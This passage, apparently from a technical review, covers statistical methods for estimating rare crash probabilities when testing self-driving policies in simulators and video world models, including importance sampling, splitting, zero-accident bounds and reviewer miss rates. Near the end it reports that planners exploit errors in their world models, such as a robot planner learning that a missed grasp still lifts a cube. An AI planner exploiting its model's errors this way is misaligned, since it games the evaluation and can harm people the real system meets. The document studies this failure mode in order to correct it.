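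| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

With the centre at 8, nearly every draw crashes, but most are far more extreme than a typical crash and have tiny weights, so the estimate depends on the few draws near 4. A tester therefore can't judge a proposal by how many crashes it produces.

The savings can be as large in simple driving scenarios. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, tested a collision-avoidance system against cars that cut in ahead of it. They described each cut-in by the other car's speed, its distance and the time to collision. Sampling from an altered distribution of these numbers reduced the testing effort by almost four orders of magnitude. The weights depend on how probable extreme cut-ins normally are, but a single curve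 fitted to all recorded lane changes mostly reflects the ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues therefore fitted separate curves to different parts of the range, using 403,581 recorded lane changes.

### Learning a proposal in rounds

When a scenario has many random quantities, the tester doesn't know in advance which of them to shift. The cross-entropy method learns a proposal by repeating three steps:

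1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal and compute their severity scores.
2. Select the most dangerous share, such as 1%. If more than that share already crosses the real danger threshold, select everything that crosses it.
3. Change the proposal's settings so that the selected scenarios become as probable as possible, counting each one by its importance weight.

In the example with the threshold of 4, the first batch comes from the standard bell curve, and its top 1% starts at about 2.33 and averages 2.67. The second batch is centred on 2.67, and more than 1% of it exceeds 4. The weighted average of the draws above 4, about 4.23, becomes the next centre. Two rounds are enough to find a good proposal for an event that a plain sample of 1,000 would probably miss.

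O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a motorway scenario with five other vehicles and about 500 random quantities, including the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights of the neural network that imitates human drivers. The learned proposal boxed in the ego vehicle and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

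That gain is modest compared with the earlier figures. For one policy, the team estimated the probability that the minimum time to collision falls to 0.14 seconds or less. With 100,000 drives from the learned proposal, the estimate was 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9, compared with 20 ± 14 from 100,000 plain drives. But learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 drives, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 drives would have had a relative error of about 37%, compared with 45% for the learned proposal. For an event this rare, learning a proposal is worthwhile only if the tester can reuse it or find it with fewer drives. For a second policy, which used camera images, the team needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 drives to learn the proposal.

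Having many random quantities limits the gain from importance sampling. A scenario's importance weight is a product of ratios, one for each independent quantity, so small shifts in many quantities can produce weights that differ enormously between scenarios. To keep the calculation stable, O'Kelly and colleagues limited the shift in the average of each network weight to 0.01.

A tester can also shift a few meaningful quantities. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, searched over how much the driver who cuts in values distance, time to collision and progress. In a cut-in scenario with two random quantities, their method was about 10,000 times as fast as plain sampling and 33% faster than the cross-entropy method. The result also describes the kind of driver who causes the crashes.

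### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting avoids importance weights. It places a series of easier thresholds between ordinary driving and the dangerous event, and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one to the next:

P(f ≤ γ) = P(f ≤ γ₁) × P(f ≤ γ₂ | f ≤ γ₁) × … × P(f ≤ γ | f ≤ γₘ)

Here f is the severity score, and γ₁ to γₘ are the intermediate thresholds. If each of six factors is 1/10, the event has a probability of one in a million, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of 1/10. With independent samples at each stage, an overall error of 10% takes about 5,400 rollouts per stage, or about 32,000 in total, instead of 100 million.

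The samples for the later stages have to come from rollouts that have already passed the previous threshold. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, tested a car that has to change lanes around an obstacle. The only randomness was in the car's perception, which a separate model imitated, including how often a laser-based detector misses objects. The procedure was as follows:

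1. Run 250 simulations and score how close each one came to breaking a traffic rule.
2. Set the next threshold so that it excludes the 25 safest simulations, and discard those.
3. Replace each one with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when that survivor first crossed the threshold. Simulate the rest of the copy again with new random errors.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches an actual violation.

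Each stage keeps 90% of the simulations, so the estimate is 0.9 raised to the number of stages, times the share of final simulations that are violations. This "adaptive" version chooses its thresholds as it runs. The table compares its average estimates over five repetitions with those of the cross-entropy method.

| Traffic rule | 100,000 plain simulations | Splitting | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
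| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't impede traffic | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't pass faster traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0.00035 | 0 |

Splitting's estimates were close to the reference values for the first three rules. For the rule violated least often, the average estimate was seven times too high and the estimates varied widely, although that reference value comes from only about five violations. The results also depended on how many simulations the method discarded at each stage. When it discarded too many or too few, all the simulations sometimes ended up with the same score, which left no basis for choosing which to copy.

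Splitting, like a search guided by miss distance, works poorly if the severity score doesn't rise before the accident, for example because a pedestrian is hidden until the last moment.

### Bridges instead of thresholds

A hard threshold treats a rollout that barely misses it like one that never came close. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the thresholds with a penalty that increases in stages. At stage k, the relative probability of a scenario is

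p₀(x) × exp(−βₖ × max(0, f(x) − γ))

With β = 0, this is normal traffic. As β grows, safe scenarios become less likely, and in the limit only dangerous ones remain. For example, if β is 2 and a scenario's score is 1.5 above the threshold, its relative probability is e⁻³, or about 5% of normal.

Because the penalty is smooth, the method can use the gradient of the severity score to move scenarios towards danger, while the p₀ term keeps them plausible. It then estimates the ratio between each stage and the next from samples of both, using an intermediate distribution as a bridge. The estimate is accurate only if the two stages overlap, so a neural network increases the overlap by transforming each stage into something close to a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the ratios and correcting for the share of dangerous scenarios in the last stage gives p.

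Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the test. The table shows typical relative errors over ten trials, calculated as the square roots of the reported mean squared errors.

| Test | Failures per million | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional formula | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
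| Weak car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The two racing policies had nearly the same average score, 903 and 899, so comparing averages would not have shown that one failed badly more than twice as often as the other. In the hill test, other researchers had formally proved that the controller succeeds if the car starts at rest, but with a tiny random starting speed, it failed 16 times in a million.

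Advanced methods don't always help. Splitting did worse than plain sampling in the hill test, where the failures occupy a thin, irregular region. In the two-dimensional test, plain sampling was also more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Bridge sampling's advantage grows as events get rarer, because the computation it needs rises in proportion to the square of log p, where p is the event's probability, while plain sampling's rises in proportion to 1/p.

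### Changing traffic only at critical moments

A long drive contains thousands of decisions by other drivers, and changing the probabilities of all of them would make the importance weights useless. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues change only the few that matter. The surrounding vehicles normally follow a model of human driving based on recordings. When a crash is possible within about a second, the system picks the most critical vehicle and a dangerous manoeuvre for it, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability ε that the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre.

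To find the weight of a drive, divide the normal probability of what happened at each step by its altered probability, then multiply the results. Suppose a driver would normally cut in at a critical moment with probability 1 in 10,000, and the network raises this to 1 in 10. If the car cuts in, the weight is multiplied by 0.001. If it doesn't, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. At every other moment the ratio is exactly 1, so even a long drive has a manageable weight if it contains few critical moments.

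The network learns ε by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the crash estimates vary less. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost all the training data come from moments when no crash could have happened. The "dense" version deletes those moments and joins the critical ones together, so the outcome of a drive directly affects what the network learns about the decisions that led to it. In a related task, causing as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The dense version learned that task, and the ordinary version made no progress with the same algorithm.

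On a simulated two-lane motorway, the policy crashed in about 1 in 6 million normal drives of 400 metres, and in 1 in 310 drives with the altered traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types and the impact speeds. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, plain sampling needed 190 million drives and the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre drives, the new method needed 940 times fewer.

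The team then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator, which sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car by radio. The car reacted to them as if they were there and sent its own movements back. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on a 4-kilometre motorway loop and 117 on an urban track, while plain sampling requires more than 20 million tests for each. The reported acceleration of 100,000 times comes from this comparison.

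The larger figure isn't directly comparable with the 2,100. Even an accelerated test with the realistic traffic model would have taken about 10,000 laps, so Feng and colleagues used a simplified model of human driving on the tracks. The car also received the other vehicles' positions directly, so the tests couldn't reveal a failure to detect them.

### When the proposal misses a way to fail

While developing the method, Feng and colleagues found that training the network on data collected with its own current proposal made the estimated crash rate too low. Crashes that the proposal had stopped producing were missing from the data, so training could make the estimates look more consistent by steering the proposal away from crashes that were hard to measure. They solved this by collecting the data with a fixed proposal that selects a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

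A small change to the earlier example shows that the danger is general. Suppose the car crashes if Z is at least 4 or at most −4. At 4 or above, it might overestimate the distance to the pedestrian and brake too late. At −4 or below, it might underestimate the distance, brake too hard and be hit from behind. The true probability of a crash doubles to 0.0000633, but a tester who knows only about the first kind of crash still centres the proposal on 4.

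A draw of −4 or less from this proposal has a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so 10,000 draws will almost certainly contain none. The estimate will be about 0.0000317, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of only 2%. The method is still mathematically unbiased, because a draw of −4 would have a weight of e²⁴, or 26 billion. Such draws would make up the missing half on average, but no tester will ever run enough simulations to see one.

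The error can be much larger. If the second kind of crash begins at −3 instead of −4, the true probability is 0.00138 and the estimate is 44 times too low, with the same apparent error of 2%. The tester could notice this with 10,000 plain draws, which would contain about 14 crashes instead of the 0.3 expected from the estimate. With the threshold at −4, 10,000 draws would contain no crash about half the time, and even one crash would not clearly show that the estimate was wrong.

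Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this failure gets worse as the event gets rarer. The true relative error grows exponentially with the threshold, while the error the tester sees grows only slowly. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that nearly all the draws land near the one failure region the proposal covers, so the results show no sign of the other region.

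The same happens with learned proposals. In a test with two failure regions, a cross-entropy method that could only learn a single bell curve found only one. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though their apparent error was below 5% in most cases. Estimates from splitting were 30% to 40% too low. In the lane-change tests by Innes and Ramamoorthy, the cross-entropy method produced more and more violations of the traffic-flow rule as it learned, while its estimate fell to a tiny fraction of the true value. They suggest the method had concentrated on a small set of unlikely violations.

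A tester who knows about both kinds of crash can draw half the sample from a bell curve centred on 4 and half from one centred on −4, which gives an error of 10% with about 450 draws, as before. In general, the proposal needs a component at the most likely point of each separate failure region, but finding all the regions is difficult. A tester can limit the effect of missing one by drawing, say, a tenth of the rollouts from normal traffic and using the mixed distribution to compute the weights. No weight can then exceed 10, but this exposes only the missed failures that are common enough to appear in a plain sample.

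### Settling for an upper bound

Deep-PrAE, a method from Arief and colleagues, estimates a number that should be at least as high as the exact probability of failure. It first collects scenarios with any available method and labels each as safe or failed. It then trains a neural network to separate the two, and widens the region the network labels as failures until it includes every scenario not known to be safe. Finally, it finds the most likely points of the widened region and uses importance sampling, with a component of the sampling distribution at each point.

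The method can classify untested scenarios as safe only because it assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario ends in failure, so does every scenario that is at least as extreme in all its quantities. Suppose the quantities are how hard and how long the car ahead brakes. If the policy copes with braking at 6 metres per second squared for 2 seconds, it must also cope with any braking that is both weaker and shorter. Each safe test therefore rules out failure in a block of milder scenarios, and the method treats everything outside these blocks as a possible failure.

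In the test with two failure regions, the upper bound was always valid, even though the first stage used samples from the flawed cross-entropy method. The researchers also tested a car that follows a human driver for a minute. The driver changes acceleration at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random quantities. For one version of the car, they report that 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds of computing were enough to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million, whereas plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months.

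The bound depends on the assumption, which the car-following test satisfies only approximately. A policy with a camera might violate it badly. For example, it might recognise hard braking from the brake lights and the rapidly closing gap but overlook a car that slows gently. A safe result under hard braking would then wrongly rule out failures under gentle braking. The guarantee also requires a known distribution of scenarios whose extremes become rare quickly, such as a bell curve. The bound can be far too high if the first stage finds few scenarios near the boundary between safety and failure.

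### Weights for the noise in a video model

Importance sampling needs p₀(x), and nobody can easily compute the probability of a finished video. But a tester can apply the method to the starting noise, which has a known distribution and determines the clip if the sampler adds no more noise. Shifting the noise z by a fixed array m gives the weight

w(z) = exp(|m|²/2 − m·z)

where |m| is the length of the shift and m·z is the sum of the products of matching entries. With one number and m = 4, this is the earlier e^(8−4z). If the sampler draws fresh noise at every denoising pass, the weights of the passes multiply.

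If a crash depended on only one direction in the noise, shifting the noise by 4 in that direction would work as well for Vista's array of 921,600 numbers as for a single number. But a shift spread over all the numbers is long even if each number changes only slightly. The table shows how many shifted clips give as much information as one ordinary clip about an outcome the shift doesn't affect.

| Shift of each number | Length of the whole shift | Shifted clips per ordinary clip |
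|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| 0.002 | 1.92 | 40 |
| 0.005 | 4.8 | 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 10⁴⁰ |

When the shift makes a crash more likely, that gain offsets some of this loss, but not if the shift is much longer than necessary. For example, centring the proposal on a noise array found by noise optimisation means a shift of about 960. A typical weight would then be e^(−460,800), which is effectively zero.

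Splitting avoids the weights. A tester can take the noise z behind a dangerous clip and mix in a little fresh noise ε:

z′ = √(1 − b²) × z + b × ε

where b is a small number such as 0.1. If z is ordinary random noise, so is z′, whatever the number of dimensions. The tester keeps the new clip if it still passes the current threshold and otherwise returns to the old one. After many such steps the clips represent everything the model can generate below that threshold, in the right proportions. At one to two minutes per clip, the 32,000 rollouts in the earlier calculation would take three to seven weeks on one processor. The real cost would be higher, because successive clips resemble each other. The steps can also stay near one kind of crash and never reach another, so splitting doesn't remove the danger of missing a failure.

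With either method, the estimate describes the video model at the chosen settings. Importance weights correct for the shift in the noise, but not for classifier-free guidance or gaps in the training data.

With video, a person or a program also has to decide whether a clip shows a collision, and importance sampling can magnify their mistakes. In the example with the van, a rollout with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.002, while one without has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If a program mistakes a shadow on the empty road for a collision, that one false alarm adds as much to the estimate as about 1,000 real collisions with pedestrians. A tester should therefore check the flagged clips with the largest weights first.

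## What a set of rollouts without accidents shows

A reviewer who sees no accidents in a batch of ordinary rollouts will estimate the accident probability at zero. The usual formula for Monte Carlo error also gives zero, which can't be right. But the reviewer can calculate how high the probability could be before a batch without accidents would be surprising.

### The rule of three

If each of n independent rollouts contains an accident with probability p, none of them does with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

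p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications. They stated it for series of more than 30 patients, so a batch of 16 rollouts needs the exact formula. The last column of the table compares each bound with the earlier estimate that a police-reported crash occurs in one in six million eight-second stretches of average American driving.

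| Rollouts without an accident | 3/n | Exact bound | Bound compared with average driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.8% | 17.1% | 1 million times as high |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 18,000 times as high |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 6 times as high |

A reviewer needs a prior, a distribution describing what they believed before watching, to say that the risk is below 3/n with 95% probability. The bound doesn't include one, so it doesn't support that statement. With a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely, the expected risk after 16 clean rollouts is 1 in 18. With another standard prior, which favours values near 0 and 1, it is 1 in 34. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice, and recommends using all the available information instead. A reviewer might start from the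 crash rate of average driving, 1 in 6,000,000, and give it as much weight as six million earlier rollouts. Another 1,000 clean rollouts would then lower the estimate only to 1 in 6,001,000.

The same paper warns that using the upper bound to be cautious may backfire in later decisions. Suppose a planner has 1,000 accident-free rollouts for driving on and 16 for braking. The upper bounds are 0.3% and 17%, so braking looks far more dangerous only because the planner simulated it less.

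### The same calculation for road miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to real test drives. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for a confidence level C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the injury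 rate is no higher.

When the RAND report appeared, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since passed 200 million, so the required distance is now within reach. But the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a passage quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list. If a company replaces its driving software after 150 million miles, or starts to operate in snow, the earlier miles are only indirect evidence about the new situation.

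Simulation avoids this problem, because a developer can run the new software through all the old scenes overnight. At 25 miles per hour, it takes about 5 billion eight-second rollouts to cover 275 million miles. That is too many for a video model that takes a minute per clip, but Waymo has already simulated tens of billions of miles. With a fast enough simulator, the number of rollouts is no longer the main limit, and the result depends on which scenes they start from and how well the simulator matches the world.

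### Many rollouts from one scene

The rule of three assumes that every rollout is an independent draw from the situations the tester wants to judge. A thousand rollouts that start at the same parked van are independent draws of what might happen at that van, but they provide almost no evidence about other streets.

Suppose 1% of starting scenes are dangerous, with a 10% chance of an accident per rollout, and the rest have no risk. The average risk is then 1 in 1,000 per rollout. A tester who can run 1,000 rollouts can divide them among starting scenes in several ways.

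| Starting scenes | Rollouts per scene | Chance of seeing no accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 20 | 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 10 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |

If all the rollouts come from a single scene, the result depends almost entirely on whether that scene is dangerous. When each scene has many rollouts, the n in the rule of three is closer to the number of scenes than to the number of rollouts. If 20 randomly chosen scenes produce no accidents, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 14% of all scenes are dangerous enough for an accident to appear in their rollouts.

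Even this requires choosing the scenes at random from the traffic the policy will meet. Scenes from a company's own recordings cover only the places, hours and weather in which its cars have already driven.

Running rollouts from more scenes doesn't remove errors that all the rollouts share. If the network has never learned that a pedestrian can emerge from behind a van, no pedestrian will do so in its rollouts, even across a thousand scenes with different vans.

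### From the model's probability to the real one

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the probability of an accident in the model at the chosen settings. A tester who knows how far the model departs from reality can add that error to the bound.

Let P(A) be the real probability of an accident in some situation and M(A) its probability under the model. The two can't differ by more than the total variation distance (TV), the largest gap for any event, so

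P(A) ≤ M(A) + TV

Suppose three million clean rollouts have shown that M(A) is at most one in a million. If TV is 0.01, the real probability may still be as high as 1.0001%. The first 300 clean rollouts already give a bound of 2%, and the other 2,999,700 lower it by only about one percentage point. The bound can be near one in a million only if TV is about that small too. On the simple scenes of PAWBench, the measured distances averaged 0.31.

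The bound is loose because it has to cover a worst case that can occur. For example, a model could copy the world perfectly except that it replaces every crash with a near miss. If 1% of real futures contain a crash, the model's TV is only 0.01, even though none of its rollouts contain one.

A tester can't solve the problem by measuring TV more precisely. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that their significance test can produce evidence that a model is miscalibrated, but not that it is calibrated. To rule out a distance of one in a million, a tester would need millions of real outcomes from the same kind of situation. If the tester sorted those outcomes into "accident" and "no accident", the distance would be the difference between P(A) and M(A), and measuring it would require the real accident rate, which the simulation was supposed to provide.

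Small errors can also add up over a rollout. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a model that receives its own predictions as input drifts away from its training data. If the total variation distance (TV) is at most 0.0001 at each of 80 steps, the TV for the whole rollout can be as high as 0.008, which is 8,000 times the probability of a one-in-a-million accident.

### A limit on underweighting

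A different condition would make clean rollouts useful. Suppose the model never underweights any event by more than a factor K:

P(A) ≤ K × M(A) for every event A

If the density ratio, the real probability of an outcome divided by its probability under the model, is at most K, then n rollouts without accidents show with 95% confidence that the real risk is at most about 3K/n. If K is 10, three million such rollouts bound the real risk at about 1 in 100,000. More rollouts keep improving the bound because the model's error multiplies 3/n instead of being added to it.

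In the earlier example of the parked van, a pedestrian stepped out in 1 of 1,000 real approaches but only 1 of 20,000 sampled rollouts, so K is at least 20. If the model assigns zero probability to an event that can happen, K is infinite, and rollouts without accidents are no evidence of how likely that event is.

Developers can measure the ratio for common events such as braking or changing lanes, because recordings contain thousands of them. They have almost no recorded examples of a one-in-a-million accident. Ten thousand recordings have a 99% chance of containing none, and developers then can't tell from the recordings whether the model gives the accident its correct probability, a thousandth of it, or zero.

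The training loss doesn't reveal the difference either. If a model makes a one-in-a-million event a thousand times too rare, its average logarithmic loss, a standard measure of how well it predicts the data, rises by only about 0.000006, which random variation between two training runs could easily hide. A tester can assume that the ratio for crashes resembles the ratio for hard braking, but that assumption must be based on knowledge of how crashes happen, because recordings without crashes can't confirm it.

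### Accidents that viewers miss

The upper bound of 3/n holds only if the reviewer notices every accident in the rollouts. If the reviewer notices only a share d of them, the bound rises to about 3/(d × n). Research on visual search suggests that d falls when accidents are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures somewhat like X-ray images of airport baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports a similar increase, from 10% to 31%, when the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 2%. But a second group, who could correct their last answer, missed only 10% of the rare targets. Many people had seen the target but pressed the wrong button too quickly.

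Corrections helped much less with road hazards. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each one contained a hazard.

| Condition | Missed when hazards were common | Missed when hazards were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip (50% or 4% hazards) | 18.2% | 39.7% |
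| Feedback and a chance to correct the answer (50% or 4%) | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| No feedback after each clip (50% or 4%) | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback, with fewer hazards (10% or 1%) | 36.6% | 56.9% |

In the first experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% when hazards became rare. Viewers could still tell hazards from ordinary traffic about as well, but they were more reluctant to report one. In the last experiment, warning half the participants about the effect and telling them to look for rare hazards made no significant difference.

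In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) reanalysed the data and found that viewers who received feedback missed even the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare.

People who review rollouts have an easier task in some ways than the viewers in the experiment. The clips last several seconds, reviewers can replay them, and a collision is more obvious than the moment before one. Reviewers also seldom learn whether their answers were right, and in the experiment rarity had little effect on viewers who got no such feedback. But those viewers still missed about a quarter of the hazards. If reviewers missed the same share, the bound would rise from 3/n to 4/n.

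Accidents in rollouts may also be far rarer than 1%. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which is also likely to affect anyone who watches hundreds of uneventful drives.

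Many remedies have failed, including forced delays before answering and eye trackers that show which parts of the picture a person hasn't looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by mixing 50 pictures with planted targets into 250 ordinary ones and telling participants after each planted picture where the target was. Participants then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary pictures. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones.

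A company could do the same by planting clips of known collisions among the rollouts. The share of these clips that the reviewer catches would also give an estimate of d. But if all the planted clips show cars colliding at junctions, the estimate doesn't apply to clips in which a child disappears under a bumper at the edge of the picture.

### False alarms from automatic detectors

A program doesn't get bored, but for rare events even a small false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector looks for an accident that occurs in 0.001% of rollouts, or 1 in 100,000. It catches every real one and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the safe clips. In a million rollouts it will flag

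- 10 clips with an accident
- about 1,000 clips without one

If the video-reading program has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 99% of its alarms are wrong. A tester who counted every alarm as an accident would overestimate the accident rate about a hundredfold. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. A rate of 0.1% is already optimistic for current programs, since the labels one of them gave CaliBench's videos differed from a human's in 10 of 162 cases.

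Only 1% of the 1,010 flagged clips show an accident, the same share as in the hardest of the dashcam experiments. A person who checked the clips and missed accidents at the rate measured there would dismiss about 6 of the 10 real ones as false alarms. Checking the clips with a second detector that had the same false-alarm rate would leave about one false alarm beside the ten real accidents, if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. But two detectors trained on similar footage may well make the same mistakes, such as taking a shadow for a pedestrian.

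### Choosing the action with the best imagined future

When a planner uses rollouts to choose an action, that choice makes accident-free rollouts less trustworthy. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) measures the resulting loss as regret, which is the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action the planner chose.

Suppose a car approaching the parked van has three options, and the planner minimises the seconds lost plus 1,000 times the probability of a collision. The model almost always omits the hidden pedestrian, who is the main danger of holding speed, but it correctly predicts the risk from oncoming traffic, which is the main danger of moving over.

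| Action | Seconds lost | Risk in the model | Cost in the model | Real risk | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 5.0 |
| Move to the middle | 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.5 | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| Slow down | 1.5 | 0.01% | 1.6 | 0.02% | 1.7 |

The planner holds speed, which is actually the worst of the three options, and its regret is 5.0 − 1.7 = 3.3. It chose the only action for which the model's error is large. The error for the other two is small or zero.

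The more actions a planner can choose from, the more likely it is to choose one whose danger the model has missed. If every action has a real risk of 2%, and the model independently omits the danger of each with a probability of 10%, it understates the risk by only a tenth on average. But with ten candidate actions, there is a 65% chance that at least one looks risk-free, and with 50 the chance is 99.5%. The planner will pick such an action whenever one exists, although its real risk is still 2%. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a planner an "adversarial consumer of its own model" for this reason.

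Even a calibrated model can mislead a planner that draws too few rollouts. If ten actions each carry a 10% risk of an accident and the planner simulates each one 20 times, there is a 73% chance that at least one action will show no accidents. The planner can correct this by generating new rollouts for the action it chose, since these will soon show accidents, but they won't reveal a danger that the model omits.

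Robot researchers have seen planners exploit such errors. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner learned to pick up a cube by practising in a world model. When its grasp missed, the model sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search couldn't fix this, so the researchers ran the planner, recorded its failures, retrained the world model on them, and then retrained the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The method requires the planner to fail repeatedly, which would be unacceptable around pedestrians.

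### Why an imagined accident counts for more

These problems all weaken the evidence from rollouts without accidents. A plausible accident in an unsteered rollout is often better evidence, because it points to a specific danger that the tester can check. How much better depends on the model and can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

Let s be the probability that a model generates a collision when the real scene is heading for one, and f the probability that it generates one when the scene isn't. Seeing a collision in a clip multiplies the odds that the scene is heading for one by s/f. Seeing no collision multiplies those odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f).

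The dashcam tests give rough values for two driving models. Half a second before real crashes, Vista showed the collision in 9% of scenes and the neutral world model in 86%. On uneventful clips from the same collection, they showed false collisions in 2% and 8% respectively. Suppose a tester initially puts the chance that a scene is about to end in a crash at 10%.

| Model | Chance of a crash after a clip with a collision | Chance of a crash after a clip without one |
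|---|---|---|
| Vista | 33% | 9.4% |
| Neutral world model | 54% | 1.7% |

A collision in a Vista clip more than triples the estimated danger, while a clean clip barely changes it. A clean clip from the neutral model, by contrast, lowers the odds to less than a sixth of what they were. The values of f are very uncertain, since they rest on one and four false collisions in 50 clips, but a clean Vista clip is weak evidence mainly because of the model's 9%. If a model can't generate an accident, s is zero, and no number of clean clips lowers the estimated odds of that accident.

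An imagined accident can also be worthless as evidence. If a model shows collisions equally often in safe and dangerous scenes, s/f is 1. The same is true if a tester steers the model so hard that it produces a crash from any starting scene. Even a realistic-looking accident can be wrong. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines a hallucination as output that looks plausible but has lost its connection to reality. The error can begin when the model first encodes the scene. If it encodes a shadow as a person, it may then predict realistic behaviour for a pedestrian who doesn't exist.

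The tester should therefore investigate an imagined accident before believing it. Many checks are easy, such as generating more rollouts from the same scene, calculating whether the pedestrian could have covered the distance in time, or looking for similar cases in accident reports. If the detector from the earlier example raises 101 alarms for every real accident and each takes an hour to check, finding one real accident takes about 101 hours. A company can spend that time before it releases a new policy. A car on the road can't investigate its alarms this way. If it braked hard at every one, it would brake a hundred times without reason for each accident it avoided and might cause rear-end collisions.

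### When an accident-free batch counts

A batch of rollouts without accidents is good evidence that a hazard is absent if the model reliably shows that hazard when it is present. Suppose a tester collects 100 scenes that ended with a car hitting a visible pedestrian, none of them from the training data, and generates 20 rollouts of each with the original driver's actions. If the collision appears in at least one rollout for 95 of the scenes, a batch of 20 misses this hazard about 5% of the time. Twenty clean rollouts from a similar new scene would reduce the odds of an equally serious danger about twentyfold, provided the model seldom shows the collision when there is no danger.

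The result applies only to similar hazards. The neutral model's rollouts correctly favoured braking once the pedestrian dummy had started to cross, but that doesn't justify trusting its accident-free rollouts when a pedestrian is still hidden behind the van.

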